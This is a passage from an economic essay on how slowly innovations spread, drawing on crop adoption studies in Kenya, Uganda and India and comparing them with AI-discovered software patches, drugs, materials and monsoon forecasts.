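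Pest mismatch is also a reason to suspect that Hansen and Wingender overestimate how much Africa loses from the GM bans. They projected Africa's gains from the gains in countries that allow GM crops, but existing GM maize may work less well against African pests.

The pattern of adoption can change when research moves to new places. During the Green Revolution, breeders did much more of their work in the tropics. Moscona and Sastry find that adoption of the new varieties grew most where local pests resembled those near the breeding centers. They expect the growth of farm research in Brazil, Russia, India and China to help the least productive countries for the same reason.

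### Whether AI would make local redesign cheap

Acemoglu and colleagues warn that AI itself could fit poor countries badly if companies design it for rich ones. For example, a program that saves a radiologist an hour a day is worth little to a clinic that has no radiologist.

AI-discovered innovations could have the same problem. Drugs rarely need local redesign, but someone has to choose which diseases to work on. Moscona and Sastry compare neglected crop pests with neglected tropical diseases, which have received little medical research. If companies used AI mainly to find drugs for diseases of old age, countries with young populations and a lot of malaria would gain much less.

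The optimistic reply is that AI could make it cheap to redesign an invention for each place. A company has a reason to develop a local version of a seed if:

p × A > F

Here p is the profit per hectare over the seed's life, A is the number of hectares farmers would plant, and F is the cost of developing the seed. If F is $10 million and p is $10, the company needs a million hectares to recover that cost. If AI cut F to $1 million, 100,000 hectares would be enough, and many more districts would be worth serving.

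But F covers much more than design. In the industry's survey, discovery made up only about 7 percent of the cost of a new GM trait, so free discovery would lower the minimum from a million hectares to about 930,000. To make small markets worth serving, AI would also have to reduce the cost of field trials and approvals, or governments would have to require fewer of them.

Genetic engineering also lets scientists, in principle, insert resistance to any pest without first breeding for it where the pest lives. But Moscona and Sastry write that scientists have used it almost exclusively against the problems of high-income countries. This is good reason to doubt that better tools alone will redirect research. However, few public institutes could afford to develop a GM trait. Gene editing is much cheaper, and combined with AI it might let a breeding program in Nairobi work on the stalk borer without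 waiting for a foreign company.

That program would still need data. An AI model can learn a lot about the rootworm from thousands of patents and the experiments behind them, but far less about the stalk borer. Moscona and Sastry also assume that breeders have an advantage in their own region, partly because they have test fields and local plants at hand, which a model running in a distant data center lacks.

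Breeders also need a reason to care whether a variety suits its users. An economist writing on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes research on new crop varieties that don't match what farmers want, and argues that they persist where seed markets are informal or incomplete because no competitor offers farmers something better. AI could help a breeder ask thousands of farmers what they need, but a breeder without competitors could ignore the answers.

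### Why the average gain misleads

A seed can suit a region and still not be worth buying for many of its farmers. Kenyan farmers have been able to buy hybrid maize since the 1960s, and in field trials at research stations, hybrids and fertilizer raised yields and profits by 40 to 100 percent. One early hybrid spread through western Kenya at least as fast as hybrids had spread through the American Corn Belt, but adoption then leveled off far below 100 percent.

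Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used surveys of about 1,200 Kenyan households to find out why. The share planting hybrids barely changed between 1997 and 2004, although about 30 percent of households planted them in some survey years and not in others. About 90 percent of households had used hybrids at some point, and their first use was on average nearly 20 years earlier, so few can have been unaware of them.

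Suri's explanation is that farmers differ both in what they gain and in what they have to pay. A farmer has reason to plant a hybrid if:

extra yield × maize price > extra cost of seed and fertilizer + cost of obtaining them

In a hypothetical group of ten farmers, two would gain $150 each from planting hybrids but live so far from a shop that their total cost would be $160 each. Five would gain $60 each at a cost of $20, and three would gain $20 each at a cost of $20. Only the group of five would profit, but someone who looked only at averages would expect all ten to plant hybrids, because the average gain is $66 and the average cost is $48.

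Suri found a similar pattern in Kenya. A small group that never planted hybrids would have had the highest return, about 150 percent before counting the cost of reaching a seller. A larger group planted them every time and had lower but still high returns. Farmers who switched back and forth between hybrids and other seed gained almost nothing from the hybrids.

The households with the most to gain tended to live farther from fertilizer sellers, roads, public transport and farm advisers. Government pricing also made hybrid seed harder for them to get. Nearly all of it came from one company, which charged the same price across the country, so sellers couldn't recover the cost of travelling to remote farmers and had no reason to go.

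Suri inferred the 150 percent figure for farmers who didn't plant hybrids in the years studied, using a statistical model that relies heavily on the farmers who switched. The results are less precise if the model includes two districts where many adults died during the period. A separate calculation based on distance to the nearest fertilizer seller gives a return of about 150 to 200 percent, but remote farms may differ from others in ways it doesn't account for. The finding that gains vary widely around the average is therefore more secure than the exact size of the gains.

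Suri found little sign that a lack of credit held farmers back. In 2004, 41 percent of households tried to borrow and 83 percent of those succeeded. This isn't conclusive, because farmers who expected a refusal may not have applied.

Kenyan farmers may also have been slow to replace their maize varieties because newer ones were little better. In 2004, about 70 percent of maize plots had the same hybrid, released in 1986. One early hybrid had yielded 40 percent more than its predecessor, and the next two added 16 and 12 percent, but a later one added only 1 percent. Farmers who don't switch for a 1 percent gain aren't necessarily slow to accept new technology. If AI helped breeders make larger improvements, some of these farmers might switch sooner.

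### Fertilizer at the right moment

Surveys can show who adopts a technology, but they show less reliably what would change people's decisions. Economists have therefore run experiments in which randomly chosen farmers get an offer.

In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011) studied farmers in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya. The researchers' earlier trials on farmers' own land had shown that half a teaspoon of fertilizer per maize plant earned an annual return of 52 to 85 percent, after allowing for extra labor. Shops sold fertilizer by the kilogram, yet only 40 percent of farmers had ever used it. Asked why, 79 percent said they didn't have enough money, and less than 2 percent said it was unprofitable. Nearly 98 percent of the farmers in one demonstration program planned to use fertilizer the next season, but only 36 percent did.

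Duflo and colleagues suspected that farmers were putting off buying fertilizer. Farmers have money after the harvest but don't need fertilizer until months later, when they have often spent the money on other things. To test this, a charity's field officers visited randomly chosen farmers soon after the harvest. They offered fertilizer at the normal price with free delivery if the farmer paid during the visit. In the first season, 45 percent of the 204 farmers who got this offer used fertilizer, compared with 34 percent of 673 who didn't.

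In the second season, the researchers varied the timing and the price:

| Offer | Share using fertilizer |
|---|---|
| No offer | 28% |
| Free delivery, soon after harvest | 38% |
| Free delivery, at a time the farmer chose in advance | 47% |
| Free delivery, when the growing crop needs fertilizer | 33% |
| Free delivery at half price, when the growing crop needs fertilizer | 41% |

Each group had between 102 and 208 farmers, so small differences between the rows could be due to chance. The group without an offer had used more fertilizer in the past, which makes the offers look less effective than they were. Duflo and colleagues estimate that early free delivery, which saved farmers only about half an hour of walking, raised fertilizer use by 47 to 70 percent, at least as much as the half-price offer later in the season.

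According to J-PAL's *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, a summary from a research network that promotes such experiments, the early offer did not increase farmers' fertilizer use in later seasons. If they had gone without fertilizer only because they didn't know how well it worked, one good harvest should have taught them to keep using it. An AI adviser might be able to remind farmers to buy early, but a reminder alone might not have the same effect as the offer in the experiment, which came from someone who would take their money immediately and deliver the bag.

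Duflo and colleagues disagree with Suri about how rational farmers are. Suri thinks most non-adopters make sensible decisions given the cost of getting seed and fertilizer. But in Busia, where Duflo and colleagues worked, the return on fertilizer stayed above 48 percent a year even after deducting half an hour's wages for the trip, so distance can't explain why most farmers there didn't use it. Both could be right, because Suri's most striking cases are households far from a seller, while a typical farmer in Busia could walk to a market in half an hour. They agree that unfamiliarity was not the main problem.

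### Doubts about what is in the bag

Some farmers avoid fertilizer because they suspect that dealers have diluted it. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, sent people posing as ordinary customers to 129 shops in Uganda. They bought 369 samples of urea, a common fertilizer that should be 46 percent nitrogen. Laboratory tests found an average of 31.8 percent, so the share of nitrogen missing was:

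(46 − 31.8) / 46 = 0.31

The researchers also bought hybrid maize seed at 30 shops and planted it at research stations beside authentic hybrid seed and farmer-saved seed. From the harvests, they estimated that less than half the shop seed was authentic. A farmer who bought both products at this quality earned an average return of about zero, but would have earned over 80 percent with authentic products.

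Buyers couldn't judge quality by price, since weak urea cost about as much as strong urea. Trying the product doesn't help much either. Suppose yields on similar plots have a standard deviation of 30 percent of the average, and diluted fertilizer lowers the average by 10 percent. To see a difference twice as large as its standard error, a farmer would need about 8 × (30/10)², or 72, plots with each kind. Bold and colleagues calculate that most farmers wouldn't detect ordinary levels of dilution even after several seasons. An honest dealer therefore has trouble earning a reputation that would justify a higher price.

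Later studies cast doubt on how common diluted urea is. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) reports that when Michelson's team tested urea from every dealer in one region of Tanzania, less than 1 percent of samples were short of nitrogen. Other studies in the region also found good urea. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, such tests need cautious interpretation and seed is even harder to assess. Bold and colleagues found the correct 46 percent nitrogen in urea they bought from a wholesaler, which makes a simple laboratory error less likely. Still, most of the evidence now suggests that urea is usually sound. Bold and colleagues' results for seed are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on nitrogen tests.

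Tanzanian farmers distrusted the urea even though it was good. When Michelson and colleagues began their experiment, 77 percent had concerns about its quality. The researchers worked with a well-known local university and randomly split the region's markets into two groups. Dealers in one group got posters and pamphlets saying that tests had found their urea to be good, and people from the university held meetings in 75 nearby villages. The share of farmers using urea rose by 10 percentage points, or about 27 percent, and the amount used per acre rose by 46 percent.

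Maize yields didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment doesn't establish that farmers ended up better off. It shows that accurate information can raise adoption when people wrongly distrust a good product. But laboratories first had to test the urea, and the message came from an institution farmers already trusted. Farmers might not believe an AI adviser they have never dealt with. And if the urea really were diluted, telling farmers it was good would harm them.

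### Fear of losing the crop

A farmer who spends money on fertilizer can lose it all in a flood or drought. Suppose fertilizer costs $20 and adds $50 to the harvest in a good year but nothing in a bad one. If nine years in ten are good, the average profit is 0.9 × 50 − 20, or $25. If only half are good, the average profit is $5, and the farmer loses $20 in each bad year. A farmer with no savings may reasonably decide not to buy fertilizer even though the average profit is positive.

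Insurance is one solution. *Technological Innovations, Downside Risk, and the Modernization of Agriculture* (Emerick, de Janvry and colleagues, 2016) cites several experiments, including one by Dean Karlan and colleagues on insurance and credit among farmers in Ghana, as evidence that weather insurance leads farmers to invest more. But few farmers buy it without a large subsidy. Many policies pay out according to a measure such as rainfall rather than each farm's losses, so a farmer can lose the crop and receive nothing. Other farmers don't trust the insurer, can't afford the premium or don't understand the policy.

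Emerick and colleagues tested a seed that reduces the risk directly. Swarna-Sub1 is almost identical to Swarna, an old rice variety still popular in eastern India, but it survives floods much better. The researchers randomly selected 64 of 128 flood-prone villages in the state of Odisha, and five farmers in each selected village received five kilograms of the new seed.

The second year had no floods, so the two varieties should have yielded the same. But the farmers who had received Swarna-Sub1 harvested about 280 kilograms more per hectare, or around 10 percent. They had spent about 10 percent more on fertilizer and were 36 percent more likely to borrow. More of them also transplanted their rice by hand, which takes more work than scattering the seed.

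Floods hit a typical field in about 19 percent of years, and the new variety saves at most two tons per hectare when they do, so the direct benefit averages at most 380 kilograms a year. The extra 280 kilograms from farmers' own investments is more than two-fifths of the total gain. Emerick and colleagues can't be certain that reduced fear caused the extra investment. Lenders may also have become more willing to lend, for example.

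The farmers already grew Swarna and got the new seed for free, so the experiment doesn't measure how many other farmers would buy it. The result is still encouraging for AI-assisted breeding, because the new seed led farmers to take risks without insurance or irrigation. Breeders who want people to use a crop might do well to choose one that rarely fails, even if its best harvest is no larger. Drug developers could similarly favor medicines that still work when patients miss a dose.

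### Water, roads and guaranteed prices

The first high-yielding varieties offered less protection from bad weather. *The Technology Adoption Puzzle* (de Janvry, 2016) notes that farmers who depended on rain adopted them less, even on good land in places such as eastern India. The gap lasted for decades. In 2007, farmers in Odisha and three other low-yielding Indian states used 73 to 110 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare, less than half as much as farmers in West Bengal or Andhra Pradesh.

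Irrigation lets the plants use more fertilizer and makes the farmer less likely to lose the money spent on it. Roads lower the cost of fertilizer and raise the price a farmer receives for grain. If trucking adds $5 to the cost of a bag of fertilizer and takes $5 off the value of each bag of maize, the same seed can be profitable near a town and lose money in the hills.

Widespread adoption can also lower the price of the crop. If every farmer in a region harvests 30 percent more and the price falls by 25 percent, each farmer's revenue falls by 2.5 percent (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975), before paying for the fertilizer. India's government reduced this risk in the 1960s by guaranteeing grain prices, and it imported fertilizer to go with the new seeds. The unpatented seed was therefore only one part of an expensive public program, and countries that received only the seed shouldn't have expected the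 same results.

State support still affects fertilizer use. Bold and colleagues report that 78 percent of farm households in Malawi used some fertilizer, compared with 7 percent in Uganda in 2012 and 2013. Malawi's government paid up to 90 percent of the price for farmers in its program, while Uganda had no national subsidy. The two countries differ in other ways, but Bold and colleagues think the lack of a subsidy is probably an important reason for Uganda's low use.

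Subsidies are expensive. Duflo and colleagues cite estimates that fertilizer subsidies took almost 2 percent of Zambia's government budget and 0.75 percent of India's national income in 1999–2000. Wealthier farmers with more land often benefit most. A large subsidy can also lead farmers to use so much fertilizer that the extra harvest is worth less than it costs the country. In Busia, a full teaspoon of fertilizer per plant lost money at the normal price but paid well with a two-thirds subsidy.

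### What better information can fix

AI is likely to provide advice much more cheaply than water, roads or money. Its effect on adoption therefore depends on which obstacle is stopping people:

| Obstacle | What would remove it | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing which product or dose pays | Information | Advice for each field or patient |
| Wrongly distrusting a good product | Tests and a trusted messenger | Cheap explanations, if people trust them |
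| Diluted or fake products | Inspection and penalties | Help in choosing what to inspect |
| A product designed for other conditions | Research money and local trials | Cheaper design |
| Money spent before it is needed | Well-timed offers, savings or credit | Reminders |
| Fear of losing the investment | Insurance or a safer product | Design of safer products |
| No seller nearby | Roads and a reason to sell there | Better planning of deliveries |
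| No water, electricity or clinic | Public or private investment | Designs that need less of them |

Information alone fully removes only the first obstacle. That obstacle can still matter, because official advice is sometimes wrong for the people who receive it. Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended hybrid seed with fertilizer both at planting and later, but this combination earned low or negative returns on farms in Busia. Half a teaspoon of fertilizer, applied only after the seeds sprouted, was a much better investment. An AI adviser with good local data could help farmers find such rules in thousands of places without a separate research project in each.

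Better advice could also lower adoption. Some of the Kenyan households that started and stopped using hybrids gained nothing from them, and an accurate adviser would tell them not to buy the seed. They would be better off, but the drop in hybrid use would look like a failure of the technology.

Advice mostly raises the speed of the diffusion curve, b, while water, roads and redesigning the innovation for local conditions mostly raise its ceiling, K. Suppose 30 of 100 farmers have the water and the nearby shop they need to profit from a seed. An excellent AI adviser might persuade all 30 in three years instead of ten, but the other 70 would still have good reason to refuse.

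## How far AI discoveries have come into use

AI systems have already found software flaws, drugs and materials, so researchers can check how many people benefit from these discoveries. Software fixes ought to spread most easily, because a patch, which repairs a flaw, needs no field trial, clinic or factory, and a million copies cost hardly more than one.

### Flaws in open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone can read, use and change. Much of the internet depends on it, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so that they can look for security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for November 2:

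| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2 percent of the possible flaws had led to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the reviewed ones.

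Critics use a smaller number. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which has one entry per flaw, and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about. Garrity's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

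Anthropic's two counts of repairs, 629 and 217, don't match. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted the same mismatch in September, when the totals were 421 and 202, and suspected that nobody was checking the ledger carefully. Another likely reason is that Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw for a while after the patch comes out, so the ledger may lag. By the higher count, maintainers patched 208 flaws in those two months rather than 15. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures, also concluded that only part of the criticism holds up.

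Even a pace of 208 patches in eight weeks, or about 26 a week, is slow. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if no new reports arrived.

That projection is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports don't warrant a patch and many are new. In September the ledger listed about 2,300 flaws reported to maintainers, so more than half of the November total was less than two months old. If nearly all the patches were for flaws reported by September, maintainers had fixed roughly 27 percent of those flaws.

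### Companies that repair their own code

Microsoft has been much faster. On October 13, 2026, it released patches for 1,413 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). September's batch of nearly 1,000 had already been about ten times the normal size (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In all of 2020, its previous record year, Microsoft patched 1,261 flaws. It had patched more than 4,000 in 2026 with two months left in the year, and it credits language models for finding so many.

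Other large companies have sped up too. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies own their code, pay engineers to repair it and can send updates directly to customers, while an open-source project may have one or two people who fix flaws in the evening.

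Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many flaws the company has found but not yet patched, so its success rate can't be compared with the 12 percent for open-source software. The same is true of most of Project Glasswing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of its partners and doesn't say how many of the flaws they fixed. As KIberblick points out, flaws that partners quietly repair in their own products never appear in the public ledger. The ledger therefore covers the software where repair is likely to be slowest.

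### Why a free repair still takes time

The first delay is checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company now lets maintainers ask for unreviewed findings and do the checking themselves.

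The results have been mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were minor, and nine were undecided. Garrity takes this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's statement that 94 percent of reviewed findings are real. The curl reports are weak evidence against that figure, since they apparently hadn't gone through the outside review. But the figure is generous, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

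Maintainers may have good reason to leave some real flaws unrepaired. Of the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers scored, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical in severity, but maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. VulnCheck has traced the discovery of 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two. The real number could be higher because victims don't notice every attack, but many of the unrepaired flaws probably do little harm.

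Next, someone has to write the patch without breaking anything that depends on the old code. AI can draft it, but a person should still review the draft. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

At this stage, software repairs resemble seeds because each project needs its own repair, much as each maize district needed its own hybrid. Anthropic's reports went to 680 separate projects, and a patch for a web server won't fix a word processor. Someone has to write each patch before it can be copied for free.

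Some repairs also require several groups to act together. If the flaw is in a shared technical standard, every program that follows the standard may have to change. Flaws in critical infrastructure can also take longer to fix, because a power company, for example, can't restart its control system whenever a patch comes out. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) lists both kinds of flaw among those that can't always be fixed within 30 or 45 days.

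Finally, users have to install the patch. They are often slow to do so, much as farmers are slow to replace older crop varieties with newer ones. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Moody's found in October 2026 that even flaws under attack typically take three months to patch. Krebs reports warnings that Microsoft's enormous batches of patches are straining corporate security teams. Many of those teams test updates before installing them, so their workload grows as Microsoft fixes flaws faster.

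A delay in repairing software can be worse than a delay in planting a better seed. An unused seed harms nobody, but a flaw that one AI system can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, whose user may be a criminal. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Some of these may not be separate discoveries by outsiders, but Anthropic also says it sees more rediscovery as models improve.

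For this reason Anthropic will give maintainers less time to fix flaws. It now normally waits 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, it will wait 30 days if they are serious and 45 days otherwise. The shorter deadline gives maintainers a stronger reason to hurry without adding to the hours they can work. Anthropic offers them free AI tools and says it will agree on a sustainable pace before sending a large number of reports. Some serious flaws have already passed the 90-day limit, and Anthropic has given their maintainers another 30 days.

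### A drug in its last round of trials

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is further along in development than most medicines designed with AI. Insilico chose the molecule in February 2021, after about 18 months of work. It then had to test the drug in people. Phase I trials check safety in a small group, Phase II trials look for a suitable dose and signs of benefit, and Phase III trials use a larger group to test whether the benefit is real.

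Xu, Ren and colleagues published the Phase II results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a test of safety, but they also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which falls as the disease progresses. In the 18 patients on the highest daily dose, it rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters. In the 17 patients on the placebo, it fell by 20.3. The difference is:

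98.4 − (−20.3) = 118.7 milliliters

The result is encouraging, but the groups were very small. Combining each group's published uncertainty gives a rough 95 percent range for the difference, from just below zero to about 245 milliliters, so chance could still explain the result. Some patients also stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhea.

Only a larger trial can settle the matter. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reported the move to Phase III in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose. The company still has to recruit the other patients, and Phase III trials for this disease usually follow each patient for about a year. Regulators then have to review the results, and until they approve the drug, almost nobody outside a trial can take it.

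Faster discovery alone would help little now. About five and a half years passed between the choice of rentosertib and its first Phase III dose. If Insilico's AI had found the molecule in a day instead of 18 months, Phase III might have begun in early 2025 rather than September 2026, and the drug would probably still be waiting for approval.

AI could save more time by finding drugs that are less likely to fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had so far succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, about 40 percent had succeeded, which is similar to the usual rate, but the sample was very small. If the pattern is real, AI has been better at designing safe molecules than at working out which ones will treat a disease. Amodei's argument for short trials depends on the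 second ability, because it assumes drugs that work very well.

### Materials that exist mostly as predictions

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published GNoME, an AI system that predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. It proposed about 381,000 new crystals. Other laboratories had made 736 of them, or about 0.2 percent, without following GNoME's suggestions. This is evidence that its predictions can be right, but it doesn't show how many materials have been made because of GNoME.

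The same year, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that uses AI to choose recipes and mixes and heats the ingredients itself. The team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then reexamined the measurements and argued that A-Lab hadn't made anything new. They thought many of the supposed discoveries were known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the prediction assumed. Such disputes make AI discoveries hard to count, since even experts with the data can disagree about whether a material is new.

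Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used software to screen more than 32 million candidate battery materials and narrowed them to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made one of the leading candidates, which replaces up to 70 percent of the lithium in one battery component with sodium, and built a working prototype. The laboratory work took about nine months, roughly 80 times as long as the screening.

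None of these projects reported a product on sale. A stable crystal may be useless, or too expensive to make by the ton. A battery maker also has to know that a material will survive thousands of charges, then fit it into a factory built for something else. Amodei's point that many discoveries could have been made earlier has little relevance here, because materials science now has far more candidates than anyone can test.

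### A forecast for 38 million farmers

A weather forecast reached more people in a single year than any other AI discovery. In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, telling them up to four weeks ahead when the monsoon rains would arrive in their area. The forecasts combined AI weather models from Google and the European weather center with Indian rainfall records. They also correctly predicted that the rains would stall for about three weeks on their way north.

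A farmer who sows too early can lose the seed to a dry spell, and one who sows too late shortens the growing season. The messages went to the equivalent of about 27 percent of India's farm holdings, which numbered about 146 million in the 2015–16 agricultural census. Hybrid maize took several years to reach that share even in Iowa.

Farmers who receive a forecast do not always act on it. The ministry's call centers later telephoned farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, and between 31 and 52 percent said they had changed their planting decisions, mostly when to prepare the land and sow. If those shares held in all 13 states, the forecasts would have influenced 12 to 20 million farmers. But the survey had no comparison group, and some farmers might have made the same changes without the message.

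An earlier experiment provides better evidence that forecasts change behavior. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly chose which of 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana would receive a forecast of when the monsoon would begin. Farmers planted less land if they learned that the rains would come later than they expected, and spent more on their crops if they got good news. However, the forecasts came from an older method, and people delivered them in the villages, so a text message might have less effect.

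Unlike seed, a forecast doesn't require farmers to buy anything or find a shop, which is why it could reach tens of millions of people in one season. But it is useless by the next year, while a farmer can save wheat seed and plant it again. A forecast is also harder to test. Because the monsoon begins only once a year, a farmer would need many years to learn whether the forecast works better than local custom, so trust has to come from something other than the farmer's own trials.

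India's experience with soil tests suggests that many farmers can receive advice without following it. Since 2015 the government has given farmers cards that recommend how much fertilizer to use. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (Vedamurthy, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 3,600 farmers in which 82 percent knew of the cards but only 48 percent followed their recommendations. Laboratories often returned results too late to use, and one soil sample represented several farms. More farmers followed the advice when an adviser explained it in person.

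Vedamurthy and colleagues conclude that most farm AI in India is still at the pilot stage, and that poor data holds it back more than poor algorithms do. Advice also needs local adaptation. *From Pilots to Proof* (Sirsikar, Mohan and Pradhan, 2026) describes a voice assistant for Telugu-speaking farmers. Building its speech technology took more than 30,000 hours of recorded farm conversation in ten languages, which contained over 5,000 previously undocumented local terms. At the panel discussion the paper summarizes, Kishore Kumar of the crop institute ICRISAT argued that such projects should count changed decisions rather than people reached. By that standard, the monsoon forecasts changed decisions for perhaps half as many farmers as the number of messages suggests, or fewer.

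### The cases together

| Case | When AI found it | Stage | Share of possible users reached | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in open-source software (Anthropic's count) | November 2025 to November 2026 | 629 patched out of 5,087 reported | Unknown, since nobody counts installations | People to check reports and write patches |
| Flaws in Microsoft's software | Mostly unpublished | Over 4,000 patched in 2026, many of them found with AI | Unknown | Customers' time to test and install patches |
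| Rentosertib | About 2019 to 2021 | Phase III began in September 2026 | Almost none outside trials | Proof that it works |
| GNoME's crystals | 2023 | Other laboratories had made 736 of 381,000 | None reported | Making them and finding a use |
| Low-lithium battery material | About 2023 | Working prototype | None reported | Durability, cost and factories |
| Monsoon forecasts | New forecast each year | Sent to 38.8 million farmers in 2025 | About 27% of India's farm holdings | Trust, and the means to act on the advice |

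### Which crops the cases resemble

Software patches most resemble the high-yielding varieties. They are often free, need no government approval, and spread quickly where the necessary inputs are already in place but slowly elsewhere. Microsoft's engineers and automatic updates do the job that irrigation and fertilizer did in the well-watered parts of Asia, while a small open-source project resembles a farm that depends on rain. The comparison suggests that paying maintainers would help more than finding more flaws. AI may be able to supply some of this labor, whereas it couldn't supply water to farms, and that is the best reason to expect patches to spread faster than the wheat and rice did.

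A company can't sell a medicine or a GM crop in a country until the government allows it, but the reasons for the delay differ. Most governments that ban GM crops do so despite long experience of their use, while a drug regulator waits because nobody yet knows whether the drug works. A good Phase III result would remove most of that doubt about rentosertib, but no trial result has had that effect for Golden Rice.

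The materials are more like the 560 candidate genetic traits, of which only five reached the market, than like either kind of crop, because both kinds offered farmers a working product. Monsoon forecasts are more like the advice that came with the seeds than the seeds, but they reach people faster than any human adviser could.

### What the counts leave out

Companies are more eager to announce the first patient in a trial than a canceled project. Some failures become public, such as BenevolentAI's 2023 report that its eczema drug hadn't worked in Phase II. But when a company drops a candidate before testing it in people, it usually doesn't announce the decision. There is also no public list of AI-proposed materials that chemists tried and failed to make. Success rates based on published cases are therefore probably too high.

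The definition of an AI-discovered drug is also unsettled. Insilico describes its trial of rentosertib as the first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. But by December 2025, Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which chemists designed using physics simulations and machine learning, had already succeeded in two Phase III trials. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI discovery depends on how large a role the definition requires software to have played. If it does count, AI-discovered drugs are closer to reaching patients than rentosertib's progress suggests.

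There is also a mathematical reason why few AI discoveries would be in use today even if none of them failed. Suppose the total number of discoveries grows by a factor g every year, and each one takes L years to reach its users. The share that has had time to arrive is:

share in use = 1 / g^L

If the total number of discoveries doubles every year and each takes one year to reach users, half of all discoveries are in use at any time. If each takes ten years, the share is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent. Faster discovery makes the share smaller, even though the number in use keeps growing. Both Clancy and Besiroglu would therefore expect the low shares for drugs and materials at this point. The time each discovery spends at each stage is a better test of who is right, and measuring it for drugs will take several more years of trials.

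## How much slow spread lowers a growth forecast

A delay in adoption postpones the growth that a discovery brings, and a low ceiling on adoption reduces the total gain. But if discoveries improve some kinds of work and never others, the unimproved work can hold down the growth rate itself, even when everyone adopts every discovery immediately.

Seed history has clear examples of delay. Brazilian farmers got free access to GM maize 13 years after American farmers did, then planted it faster. The years a seed spends in development and approval also delay its spread. Hybrid maize in Kenya and on the dry edge of the Corn Belt are clear examples of low ceilings. A ban on GM crops acts as a low ceiling while it lasts, and bans have prevented nearly two-thirds of the gain that existing GM crops could deliver worldwide. The evidence on work that never improves is less direct and comes mainly from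 American farm productivity.

### A ten-year burst that takes thirty years

Suppose the best available technology improves by 20 percent a year for ten years and then stops improving. Someone who always uses the latest version ends up producing 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as much as before. Now suppose that users lag behind by different amounts, spread evenly from 0 to 20 years. A twentieth of them are less than a year behind, another twentieth are one to two years behind, and so on. Ignore all other growth, and measure output by averaging its logarithm over users, so that a given percentage gain counts equally for everyone. Then:

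yearly growth in average log output = ln(1.2) × share of users in the middle of their own ten-year burst

This share rises from zero to one half over the first ten years, as more users begin and none have finished. It stays at one half for the next ten years, because users finish as fast as others begin, and then falls to zero over the last ten. The burst therefore lasts thirty years instead of ten. At its peak, average log output grows by 0.182 × 0.5, or 0.091, a year, which is about 9.5 percent. Users still end up producing 6.2 times as much, but growth peaks at less than half the 20 percent that counts as explosive.

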